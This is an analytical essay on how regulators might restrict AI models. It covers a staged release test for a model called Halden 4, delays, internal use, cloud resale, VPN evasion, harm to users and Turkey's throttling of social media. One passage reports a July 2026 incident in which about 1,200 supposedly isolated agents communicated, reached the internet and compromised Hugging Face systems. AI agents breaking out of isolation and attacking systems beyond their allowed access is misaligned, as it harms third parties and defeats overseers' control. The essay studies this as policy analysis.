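| Duration | 30 days | 60 days, renewable only after a new failed test | 60 days, renewable by a judge |
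| Test for release | At most 10 break-ins in 3,000 attempts | The same test, passed by Halden 4 | Delivery of the complete reports |
| Appeal | To a tribunal, which decides within 10 days while the measure stays in force | Hearing before the measure starts, unless attacks are under way, then the tribunal | A judge has to approve the measure first |

The test for release allows a few break-ins because requiring perfection would give unreliable results. If the test had 300 attempts and allowed no failures, a very good safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail the test about 26% of the time, while one that fails ten times as often would pass about 5% of the time. With 3,000 attempts and up to ten failures allowed, the good safeguard almost always passes and the poor one almost never does. These figures assume that the attempts resemble what real attackers would try. The testers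 should therefore keep some of their methods secret, so that Halden can't just train the model to resist the ones it has seen.

On day 25, Halden offers a new filter, but the testers still get past it 40 times. Some business customers have also connected Halden 4 to their own programs, which the first step doesn't reach. On day 30, the public goes back to Halden 3. Halden improves the filter, and on day 70 the testers get past it only six times, so Halden 4 returns for everyone. The regulator doesn't keep it offline over the missing reports, because the danger that justified taking it offline is now small.

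Halden's failure to hand over the reports is a separate breach, and it leads to the third step. Because the regulator only wants to put pressure on Halden by then, a judge must approve the measure before it starts. The measure may cost Halden more than the earlier steps did, but it takes nothing away from the people who use Halden 4. Halden hands over the reports on day 110, so its next model launches on day 120 as planned.

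Halden has therefore lost nothing by waiting until day 110. A daily fine from the date the reports were due would remove this advantage, for the same reason that a fine strengthens a freeze that ends on compliance.

The weakest part of the plan is the first 30 days, when attackers with their own software can still use Halden 4. If the regulator knows of real attacks, it should skip to the second step. The approved list is also a weakness, since large security firms would get on it more easily than a lone researcher. The regulator would need to publish the criteria for joining.

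### Slowing the service for everyone

A general slowdown can put pressure on a provider without reducing the danger, though it appeals to regulators because it is simple and every customer notices it. Suppose a regulator cuts everyone's allowance from 100 prompts a day to 50. A fraudster who needs 20 prompts to write convincing emails is unaffected, while a programmer who uses 90 loses almost half of them.

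A general slowdown could even increase the danger if users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues worry about this when a careful company restricts its own model, and it could also happen under an order that applies to only one provider. A regulator should therefore treat a general slowdown as a coercive restriction and compare it with a fine.

### Use inside the company

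All the measures in the Halden case restrict what customers can do. Halden's own staff and any AI agents the company runs for research could have kept using Halden 4 throughout.

An incident in July 2026 showed that such use can be dangerous by itself. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another managed to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Freezing new ChatGPT sign-ups or lowering the service's rate limits would have made no difference.

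Internal use also helps a company build its next model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Restricting the public service might even speed up this internal work by freeing computing power that customers would otherwise have used.

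*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the abilities to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour) separately. An order that covers only a provider's public service would restrict only part of its inference. To restrict the provider's internal use as well, a regulator would have to include it in the order and find a way to monitor it.

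In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes rules that would help with both. He argues for embedding independent evaluators in AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. He also wants the government to be able to block a company from training or internally using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators are probably the only practical check on an internal restriction, because outsiders cannot see internal use.

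A complete ban on internal use would usually be a mistake, since engineers need to run a faulty model to repair it. The order could allow safety work and forbid research that makes models more capable. That distinction is hard to enforce, though, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

### What a delay achieves

Amodei's essay also gives a recent example of a delay. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic chose to delay without an order from a regulator, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls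 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The modelled postponement is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that feeds into the next model isn't lost.

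Restricting internal use seems to slow a company more. Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasts below assume that companies wait after each new model over a long period, so they aren't directly comparable with a single six-week delay.

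| Forecast | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Lifland: AI that automates nearly all office work | About 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days later | 126 days later (60 days' wait) |

The last row comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results do not independently support Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. All of these forecasts depend on guesses about how much AI speeds up research.

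In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called Anthropic's promised 14-day wait inadequate and assumed, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks.

The forecasts suggest that delaying a provider's next release is mainly a way for a regulator to put pressure on the company. The company can lose a lot of money and prestige while its research barely slows. But the number of days by which research slows is an incomplete measure of safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than two or three days of slower progress would suggest.

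A voluntary delay is also weak evidence of how a company would respond to an ordered one. Anthropic chose the date, length and purpose of its delay, and could pick a time when waiting would do it little harm. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, which outsiders can't easily tell. A regulator that ordered a delay would need to see the provider's internal schedule from before the dispute. Otherwise, the provider could agree to postpone a launch that was already going to be late.

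### Published models and copies in several clouds

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The problem grows after publication, when, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), users retrain the model, remove its safeguards, merge it with others and upload the results, which other people then modify further. A safety test of the original model may reveal little about these later versions.

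The regulator could still stop the developer from publishing its next model or restrict the version that the developer runs on its own servers. Restricting that version may backfire, because it is often the one with working filters, and some users would switch to a copy without them. Cloud companies are a better point of control for large operations. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale use of AI, including open-weight models, runs on these companies' machines, so the companies could help identify a dangerous operation and shut it down.

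A restriction on a closed model can also be incomplete if several companies sell access to the model. Suppose 40% of a model's use goes through its provider's direct service and the rest through three cloud companies that manage their own accounts. An order covering only the direct service would leave 60% of use unrestricted. Even if all four services limited each customer to ten requests a minute, a customer using all of them could send 40 a minute.

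Access routes to a model can also reopen at different times. In July, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services first and said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. A regulator would therefore have to check each route separately, both when a restriction starts and when it ends.

Contracts could make this easier. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a copy of a model to carry out the developer's restrictions. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's cloud terms already include procedures for revoking access to certain Claude models. Under such terms, a regulator could order the provider to instruct all its partners at once, and would need a separate order only for a cloud that failed to act. Without them, it would need one order for each cloud, and perhaps a foreign regulator's help if the machines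 were abroad.

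## Circumvention and harm to users

An order can leave out a cloud provider that sells the model, and users can get around it by hiding their location, buying access through somebody else or switching to another model. People who evade a restriction escape most of its effect, so the burden falls on those who don't know how, can't afford to or would get into trouble at work for trying. An order that is easy to evade therefore harms fewer users but is also less effective.

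### Instagram in China and VKontakte in Ukraine

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) used the block to measure evasion, drawing on 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October that were geotagged in mainland China. The block was complete, so anyone who still posted from the mainland was almost certainly using a VPN. An average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day before the block, and 3,376 (53% as many) did afterwards.

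This is a high rate for a country where earlier studies had found that only 3% to 15% of internet users evaded censorship at all. It may overstate evasion among ordinary users, because people who post pictures and tag them with a place are probably keener users than people who only look. Some also had a VPN already.

A VPN installed to reach one blocked site also opens all the others, including those the user had never tried to visit. Many of the new VPN users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and expect it to be strongest when a block is sudden and the service is hard to replace. This effect is a reason for regulators to use blocks sparingly. If a regulator blocks a popular chatbot over late paperwork and a million people install VPNs, its next block will be less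 effective, even if the next service is far more dangerous.

Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte in May 2017 to counter Russian propaganda and surveillance, but using a VPN remained legal. In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko (2022) found that activity on the network fell even though the vast majority of users could get around the ban. He compared people in Crimea, where the ban did not apply, with people living within 50 kilometres of it on the Ukrainian side. According to his summary on The Journal of Politics blog (2021), at least 90% of the users on the Ukrainian side were still logging in a month or more later, but they posted much less.

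Users with strong ties to Russia cut back at least as much as other users, although they had the most reason to resist. Golovchenko concludes that convenience mattered more than politics. Switching on a VPN adds only a few seconds to each visit, but that was enough to make people cut back.

Evasion is therefore a matter of degree. A regulator would have judged the Ukrainian ban a failure by logins but a success by posts. How much reduced use lowers an AI provider's revenue depends on how it charges. A subscriber who visits half as often still pays the full monthly fee unless she cancels, whereas an API customer who sends half as many requests pays about half as much.

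Many Ukrainians moved to other platforms after the government announced its ban on VKontakte. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* reports the research group Watcher's finding that VKontakte lost 3.7 million users in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. Even if every new Facebook user came from VKontakte, the other 1.5 million people either went to a different service or did not replace it.

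Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that analysts studied more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles and found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third. The remaining users were more radical and more hostile to Ukraine. *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* (2019) explains that most pro-Ukrainian groups had left, so the remaining groups had no opposition. The ban therefore need not have radicalised anyone. A restriction on a chatbot could likewise leave behind a higher proportion of dangerous users without making any individual more dangerous.

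Golovchenko gives three conditions for a ban to reduce activity: the ban must slow access, users must have a similar service to move to, and the public must already know the banned service. A block on one popular chatbot would usually meet all three, since several others are similar. Use of the blocked chatbot would probably fall sharply, mostly because people would switch to another.

### A free VPN that students didn't use

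Evasion also depends on whether people want the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, 331 of whom already paid to get around China's censorship. They offered two-thirds of the others a fast, reliable circumvention tool, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months.

Only 55% of the students who received nothing but the tool activated it, despite repeated reminders. Laziness probably doesn't explain this, because 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the tool regularly read blocked foreign news.

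Another group received the tool along with newsletters and, later, four short quizzes that paid $2.50 each for answers found on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. By the quiz stage, those who had activated the tool read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the students in this group later paid to keep their access, which they had apparently undervalued before trying it.

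These results probably differ from the Instagram figures because Instagram's users lost something they used every day, while most of the students had never read the blocked newspapers. On this evidence, restricting an AI model in its first week should cause much less evasion than restricting one that people have used for a year. A new-user freeze should also cause less evasion than a block, because the people it excludes have not formed a habit of using the service. The students came from two Beijing universities, one of them among the best in China, and Chen and Yang warn against assuming that other people would behave the same way.

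### VPN demand in Russia and India

Russia's restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram have led to much larger numbers of VPN downloads. The five most popular VPN services were downloaded 9.2 million times from Google's Russian app store in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). The figure comes from Digital Budget, a Moscow consultancy that doesn't sell VPNs, but the figure overstates the number of new users because Russia has restricted hundreds of VPNs and people have to keep downloading replacements.

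How many Russians still use the restricted apps depends on how often they have to open them to count.

| App | Monthly Android users, September 2025 to September 2026 | Daily reach, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Down 30%, to 57.9 million | Down 43%, to 25.6 million |
| Telegram | Up about a quarter, to 114 million | Down 49%, to 40.2 million |
| MAX, the state-backed app | Not given | Up 37%, to 68.6 million |

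CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) gives the monthly figures, and Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) gives the daily ones. The figures come from different data firms and cover different periods, so Telegram may have partly recovered after May. Both trends could also be real if many people now open Telegram only once or twice a week.

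WhatsApp's monthly audience grew slightly in July and August, for the first time in a year, then fell 0.5% in September. Three months are too few to establish a trend, but people get better at getting around restrictions with practice. A restriction meant to pressure a company may therefore be most effective in its first months.

India blocked Telegram for about a week in June 2026 to prevent cheating in an exam. Downloads of major VPN apps rose 49% on the day of the announcement, from a recent average of 139,000 to 208,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *VPN downloads surge in India as government restricts Telegram* (2026). TelecomLive's *Triggered by Telegram curbs, VPN downloads hit 2026 high* (2026) reports 919,000 downloads of the top 100 VPN apps the following day, 76% above the previous week's average. Both figures come from the analytics firm Appfigures. The second represents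 about 400,000 extra downloads in a day, in a country with well over 100 million Telegram users, so most people apparently waited, used another messenger or already had a VPN.

Figures from VPN companies need more caution. According to TechRadar's *Massive VPN surge hits India as government blocks Telegram over exam fraud*, Proton VPN reported a spike of 150% above normal levels in India. Appfigures estimated that downloads of the same app rose 113% in Apple's store and 64% in Google's. Proton may have counted something else, such as new accounts. But it also benefits from headlines about a rush to buy VPNs, and a percentage means little without the starting number. Opt-in online polls are no better, because people annoyed by a block are the most likely to respond.

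### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on what users lose when a chatbot becomes unavailable comes from Italy's four-week restriction of ChatGPT in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the restriction twice and got quite different results.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days after the restriction, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a software release, a finished version for others to download. The effect then disappeared. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change, and neither group's total activity fell significantly.

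The 50% fall was small in absolute terms. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, and on a normal day around 2.4% of users like them, or roughly 23 people, published a release. Halving this means that about a dozen fewer programmers published a release on each of two days, and some of them may have released their work later in the week.

The economists also found signs of evasion. On a 100-point index, Italian Google searches about VPNs were about 21 points higher than expected over the first working week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%. Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT. The suggestion that programmers lost two days to setting up VPNs is a guess, though it fits the timing.

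*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the same economists' earlier paper. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output more broadly over four working days. Overall output did not change significantly. Among less experienced users, those with accounts created in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

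Experienced users' chance of closing an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by about 0.8 percentage points from a base of 2%. This result is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the beginners' gain in accepted changes.

Beginners did better without ChatGPT, though the gain shrank within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and beginners may have spent hours on errors that an expert would have spotted. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

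The Italian case suggests that a short restriction does little damage to programmers when substitutes are available, but it does not show that restricting an AI model helps junior programmers. Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so the study measures the loss of one tool among several. Models also write much better code now than they did in 2023, and many programmers hand over whole tasks to them.

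### Resellers, rival providers and open-weight models

A VPN defeats restrictions based on location, but a provider can also refuse customers based on their identity, payment details or past conduct. Resellers of API access get around these checks by using accounts the provider accepts to forward requests from people it would refuse. To the provider, these many users appear to be one customer with heavy usage.

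These businesses, often called relay services, are well known in China, where leading American providers don't offer their models and the government doesn't license foreign chatbots. Chinese authorities took action against relay services in 2026, so demand had evidently persisted despite both sets of restrictions.

Resale weakens a coercive restriction because the provider still gets paid, by the reseller instead of by users. It also weakens protective restrictions. If the provider finds a dangerous request and closes the reseller's account, hundreds of harmless users lose access, while the person who sent the request moves to another reseller. The harmless users also take risks, since a reseller can read everything they send and can pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

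Users can legally switch to a rival provider, which is usually easier than evading the restriction. Switching spares them most of the harm and can increase the pressure on the restricted company, which may never win them back. A restriction meant to protect people helps only if the rival's model is no easier to misuse, a point Anthropic raised about the Fable 5 order.

People don't always look for a substitute when they lose access to a source. *Censorship in Democracy* (2026) examined 677,780 tweets from seven European countries around the time of the European Union's ban on Russian state media outlets. Pro-Russian output from users in the EU fell by 13.6% compared with users outside it, and other suppliers did not make up for the drop. But a reader who loses a news outlet may not notice what is missing, whereas someone halfway through writing a program or a phishing email will look for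 another tool to finish the job.

Users whose access is restricted can switch to open-weight models, and no provider can prevent this. These models particularly suit people who misuse AI, since nobody reviews the requests. Ordinary users can fall back on them too, but the models that run on a home computer are much weaker than the best ones in a data centre. Switching is easiest for tasks that a less capable model can do.

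### An invented example with 10,000 users

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users in a country, 100 of whom intend to misuse it. The government orders a block, which 20% of ordinary users evade, compared with 80% of misusers, who have more at stake.

| | Ordinary users | Misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 9,900 | 100 |
| Evade the block | 1,980 | 80 |
| Lose access | 7,920 | 20 |

The block cuts off 80% of ordinary users and 20% of misusers. For every misuser it stops, 396 ordinary users lose the service. Misusers' share of the remaining users also rises from 1% to almost 4%.

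The block is poor protection but not necessarily worthless. If losing the chatbot costs each ordinary user €5 a month, the block costs them €39,600 in total, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least €1,980 of harm for each misuser it stops. The harm prevented might reach that level for large-scale fraud but not for spam. Stopping even one misuser could justify the cost if the misuse involved a weapon that could kill thousands.

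That last conclusion assumes that misusers who give up are as dangerous as those who don't, which is unlikely. Suppose ten of the 100 misusers account for 90% of the expected harm, and all ten evade the block. The 20 it stops are then among the other 90, who together account for only 10% of the harm. The block therefore prevents about 2% of the harm rather than 20%.

A more precise measure harms fewer ordinary users for each misuser it stops. Suppose the provider switches off the one feature that misusers need, for everyone in the world, so that a VPN no longer helps. If 500 ordinary users also relied on the feature, and 40 of the 100 misusers find a substitute elsewhere, the order stops 60 misusers, while the 500 ordinary users lose one feature and keep the rest of the service. That is about eight ordinary users affected for each misuser stopped.

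Evasion by misusers hardly matters to a coercive restriction, because there are so few of them. The block removes 79% of the provider's users in the country but probably a smaller share of its income, because the people who evade it are likely to be the keenest users, who are the ones who pay. If 1,000 ordinary users pay €20 a month and 60% of them get around the block, the provider loses €8,000 of its €20,000 monthly income, or 40%. It also saves the cost of serving thousands of users who paid nothing.

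The assumption that only 20% of ordinary users evade may be too low for a service people use every day. If 53% did, as on Instagram, 4,653 ordinary users would lose access instead of 7,920. That would cut the harm to the public by about two-fifths and ease much of the pressure on the provider. A coercive block puts pressure on the company by cutting off users who can't get around it, so a regulator can't count on both light harm to the public and heavy pressure on the company. Only customers who switch to a good rival reduce this conflict, because the provider loses their money while the customers lose little.

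### Who is left with the harm

Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers bar VPNs from work computers. An office worker may therefore have no way around a block that a student evades in minutes. People with old phones, little money or little technical confidence are in a similar position.

Evasion also makes everyday tasks harder. The Straits Times describes an interior designer in Moscow who switches on a VPN to use WhatsApp, switches it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website refuses VPN users, and keeps a second phone for MAX. In April 2026, Russian government offices, banks and large retailers began blocking online visitors who use a VPN, on the regulator's instructions. Traffic to Wildberries, the country's largest online shop, fell by 10% at about the same time. If the new rule caused the drop, the campaign against foreign messengers also drove customers away from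 a Russian retailer.

Users can also get angry at the government. Many observers think the internet restrictions, along with rising prices and the war, contributed to a fall in Vladimir Putin's approval rating from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April. That month Putin told lawmakers that relying only on bans was counterproductive. A regulator in a democracy has much less power to ignore complaints, so it should expect a provider to try to hold out until the regulator gives in.

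Businesses that have built a model into their products find it hardest to evade restrictions. A company can't quietly send its customers' insurance claims through a reseller without risking a breach of its contracts and of data protection law. Switching models also takes time. Small firms with one supplier and little cash are most vulnerable to an interruption like the one that led Legion LegalTech to sue over Fable 5.

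Some disabled people rely on chatbots to describe what they cannot see. The app Be My Eyes has used OpenAI's models since 2023 to describe photographs to blind people. In the early months of that use, the app stopped describing people's faces because OpenAI was worried about privacy and facial recognition. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user who had valued those descriptions, told the *New York Times* that he wanted the same information a sighted person gets. OpenAI's concerns were serious and the restriction was narrow compared with a national block, but it deprived blind users of information that most other people would barely have missed from the service.

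The effects of a restriction are hardest to assess for people in crisis. DFRLab's *What's Being Lost with Online Bans in the Donbas* (2017) documents how civilians near the front line used VKontakte early in the war in eastern Ukraine to learn about checkpoint queues and other things they needed to stay safe. People in crisis may use chatbots for a different purpose, to talk about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A sudden block could cut some of them off from the only place where they discuss these thoughts. But families have sued AI companies over chatbots they believe encouraged a suicide, so a restriction might also save some of the same people. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer surely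 differs between products.

Outages give some idea of how much people rely on a chatbot. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors were using it to make decisions within hours. This does not show that the outages hurt them, since many people lose less when they trade less. Outages are also short enough for most users to wait out, whereas a business that could cope with six hours offline might not survive 60 days.

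Withdrawn models are a closer comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that their work had suffered, and others wrote as though they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. No one can tell from the angriest posts how many users were seriously distressed, but a regulator that orders a return to an older model should expect some to react similarly.

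### Notice periods and exemptions

A notice period is the simplest way to reduce this harm. If a business needs three weeks to move its software to another model, an order that takes effect after 30 days causes it some expense but no outage. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is a reasonable guide to what businesses need. Notice should also reduce the gateway effect, because people with time to find a substitute have less reason to rush to install a VPN.

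A regulator loses little by giving advance notice of a restriction meant to force compliance. Customers start leaving as soon as they hear about the order, which puts pressure on the provider while everyone still has the service. If the provider complies before the restriction begins, no users lose access. Notice also gives the provider more time to stall, but a daily fine during the notice period would largely discourage that.

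Advance notice is much harder to justify for a protective restriction, because it gives people misusing the dangerous model 30 more days of access and a strong incentive to act quickly. If attackers are already using the model, the regulator should switch off the dangerous feature at once and keep the notice period for the rest of the order.

Users who depend on a service emotionally may need a gradual end more than a long warning. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chats for users under 18, it phased them out over almost a month, starting with a limit of two hours a day and then lowering it. Phasing out access makes sense when a companion app causes harm over months, but it makes very little sense when a model can help with a cyberattack in an afternoon.

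Exemptions can protect users for whom notice isn't enough, such as hospitals and blind people, but only if the model provider applies the restriction. A regulator could exempt the accounts of particular applications. An app for blind people would then keep its access to the model, and its users would not have to prove their disability by sending medical records to an AI company.

Any exemption could also let misusers in. If an exempt account can reach a model that others can't, resellers will want to buy it and criminals will want to steal it. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, suppose the regulator exempts 500 people who depend heavily on the chatbot and would not have evaded the block. If one of the 20 misusers whom the block had stopped also gets in, the regulator has spared 500 people a serious loss and given up a twentieth of the protection. That tradeoff is worthwhile for most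 dangers, but not when a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. In that case, the exempt users should get an older model or a version without the dangerous ability.

Someone in crisis can't apply for an exemption in advance, and probably wouldn't even if they could. The order should therefore require the provider to keep a basic service running for everyone, or at least a page that explains what has happened, gives the number of a local helpline and lets people download their past conversations. Throttling provides none of this, and a person in distress who waits ten minutes for a reply doesn't know that a regulator is in dispute with the company and may conclude that nobody is going to answer.

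## Abuse by states and the safeguards against it

A throttled service gives its users no sign that a government has slowed it. Critics think this makes partial restrictions particularly easy to abuse. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Partial restrictions are hard to see.
2. People struggle to contest a restriction they can't see.
3. Governments turn powers and equipment built for one purpose to other purposes.
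4. A government that gains the power to throttle AI services for safety will therefore use it against speech.

Turkey is the best place to test this argument. Its authorities have repeatedly slowed social networks since 2015, and campaigners have spent years in court trying to find out why.

### Turkey's emergency power

Turkey's procedure for uncooperative platforms under Law 5651 has never reached the throttling stage. The legal basis for the slowdowns since August 2016 is Article 60(10) of the Electronic Communications Law, No. 5809. The government added this provision by emergency decree a month after the failed coup of July 2016, and parliament made it permanent that November.

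Article 60(10) lets the president's office order unspecified "measures" when delay would be harmful and one of several constitutional grounds applies, such as national security or public order. The regulator, BTK, passes on the order, and internet providers have two hours to carry it out. The authorities then have 24 hours to send the order to a judge, who has another 48 hours to decide. The order lapses without the judge's approval.

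The authorities were already slowing the internet before this article existed. The Turkish association İFÖD lists nine slowdowns between July 2015 and July 2016, most of them after bombings, and found no statutory basis for any of them. It lists nine more since then, the first five days after the article took effect. The table shows the five most recent.

| Event | Length of slowdown | Judge's approval | Dispute over the documents, by mid-2026 |
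|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing in Istanbul, November 2022 | 8 hours | Never sought, according to İFÖD | Requests unanswered, matter taken to court |
| Earthquakes, February 2023 | 10 hours | Unknown | Final judgment against BTK in November 2024, documents still withheld |
| Attack on the aerospace company TUSAŞ, October 2024 | 16 or 17 hours | Same day | Final judgment against BTK in May 2026, documents still withheld |
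| Detention of Istanbul's mayor, March 2025 | 42 hours | Same day | Judgment against BTK in October 2025, under appeal |
| Police blockade of an opposition party's Istanbul office, September 2025 | 21 hours | Next day | Case pending |

İFÖD campaigns against these restrictions, so its descriptions of their effects deserve some caution. Its list is better supported, because BTK's own letters confirm the dates of the last three orders and of the judge's approval of each.

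The earthquake slowdown probably did the most harm. It began two days after the earthquakes, when survivors and volunteers were using Twitter to coordinate rescues and aid. İFÖD says the slowdown impaired the search for survivors, though nobody knows how many rescues it delayed.

When İFÖD's side asked for the earthquake documents, BTK cited the fight against disinformation. It gave a fuller reason for the 2024 slowdown, saying that images of the attack would create "fear, panic and turmoil in society". These concerns are real, because false reports can send rescue teams to the wrong place and pictures of victims can reach their families before the police do. But slowing a whole platform also slows corrections and messages from people saying they are alive.

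BTK, Turkey's telecoms regulator, disclosed the dates and reference numbers of the two slowdowns in 2025 but not the grounds for them. The first began on the day police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. According to the press freedom group IPI, the government had never before used these powers in anticipation of outrage over a detention it had planned. A broadcast summarised by İFÖD, a Turkish freedom of expression group, reported that the 42-hour slowdown also affected health, education and online shopping services.

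The September slowdown coincided even more closely with a protest. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2025), a statement by 15 organisations, reports that the youth branch of the opposition party CHP had called supporters to its Istanbul headquarters for 11 p.m., and that the slowdown began at 11.45 p.m. The organisations add that VPNs were not a reliable way around it, because Turkey had blocked most of the major ones years earlier. The government may have feared violence on both occasions, but nobody outside it can check whether it had grounds to without seeing the orders.

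### What OONI measured

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects results from tests that volunteers run on their own internet connections. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* examines both slowdowns of 2025 by timing the handshake that opens a secure connection. Because a slow handshake may only mean that the network is busy, OONI compared Twitter with 19 other websites that used the same address ranges, tested through the same internet provider over the same period.

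On 19 and 20 March, handshakes took much longer for Twitter but not for the other websites. The same thing happened on 8 September, on the same two large networks. This is strong evidence that somebody slowed Twitter deliberately, because congestion would have slowed the neighbouring websites too. A comparison of YouTube with 30 other websites gave an equally clear result.

The evidence on TikTok is weaker because OONI had few tests of comparable websites. Telegram's web version failed completely on both occasions, but the servers for its mobile app still responded. One internet provider, TurkNet, also blocked YouTube by returning a false address. The disruption users experienced in a single night therefore combined throttling and blocking.

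The measurements can't show who ordered the slowdown or why. OONI also groups its results by network, not by city, so they don't test İFÖD's statement that both slowdowns were limited to Istanbul.

OONI's method also detects only extreme throttling, and this limitation matters more for AI. A handshake moves very little data. If it moves 5 kilobytes, Russia's 2021 cap on Twitter would lengthen it by about a third of a second, and halving an ordinary home connection's speed would hardly change it. A regulator's first, mild step could therefore go undetected by this test. Xue and colleagues' method, which replayed a whole picture through the Russian network, is better suited to finding such a cap, but somebody has to set it up while the restriction is in force.

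### Do the premises hold?

Throttling is hard to detect, and even specialists disagree about what happened in Turkey. Human Rights Watch says the earthquake slowdown lasted about 12 hours, while İFÖD says ten. Human Rights Watch also describes WhatsApp and Signal as new targets in September 2025, although İFÖD and OONI found signs that the authorities had slowed them in March. IPI mentions restrictions after a hotel fire in January 2025 that İFÖD doesn't list. Throttling of a chatbot would be even harder to identify, because chatbots often slow down when many people use them.

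The premise that partial restrictions are hard to notice holds for throttling and quietly lowered rate limits, but not for partial restrictions in general. Anyone who looks for a removed app will see that it is missing, and a freeze on new users is obvious to anyone it turns away.

The second premise is slightly wrong about the obstacle. Turkish campaigners knew about each of these slowdowns, went to court over BTK's secrecy and won every case in the table that has reached a judgment. They still didn't get the documents, because the government refused to hand over its orders, and a government can keep an order to block a website secret just as easily. Throttling does help the authorities by letting them deny that they did anything, as OONI points out, but acting faster than the courts helps them more. The March 2025 slowdown lasted 42 hours, and the first judgment about its documents came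 seven months later.

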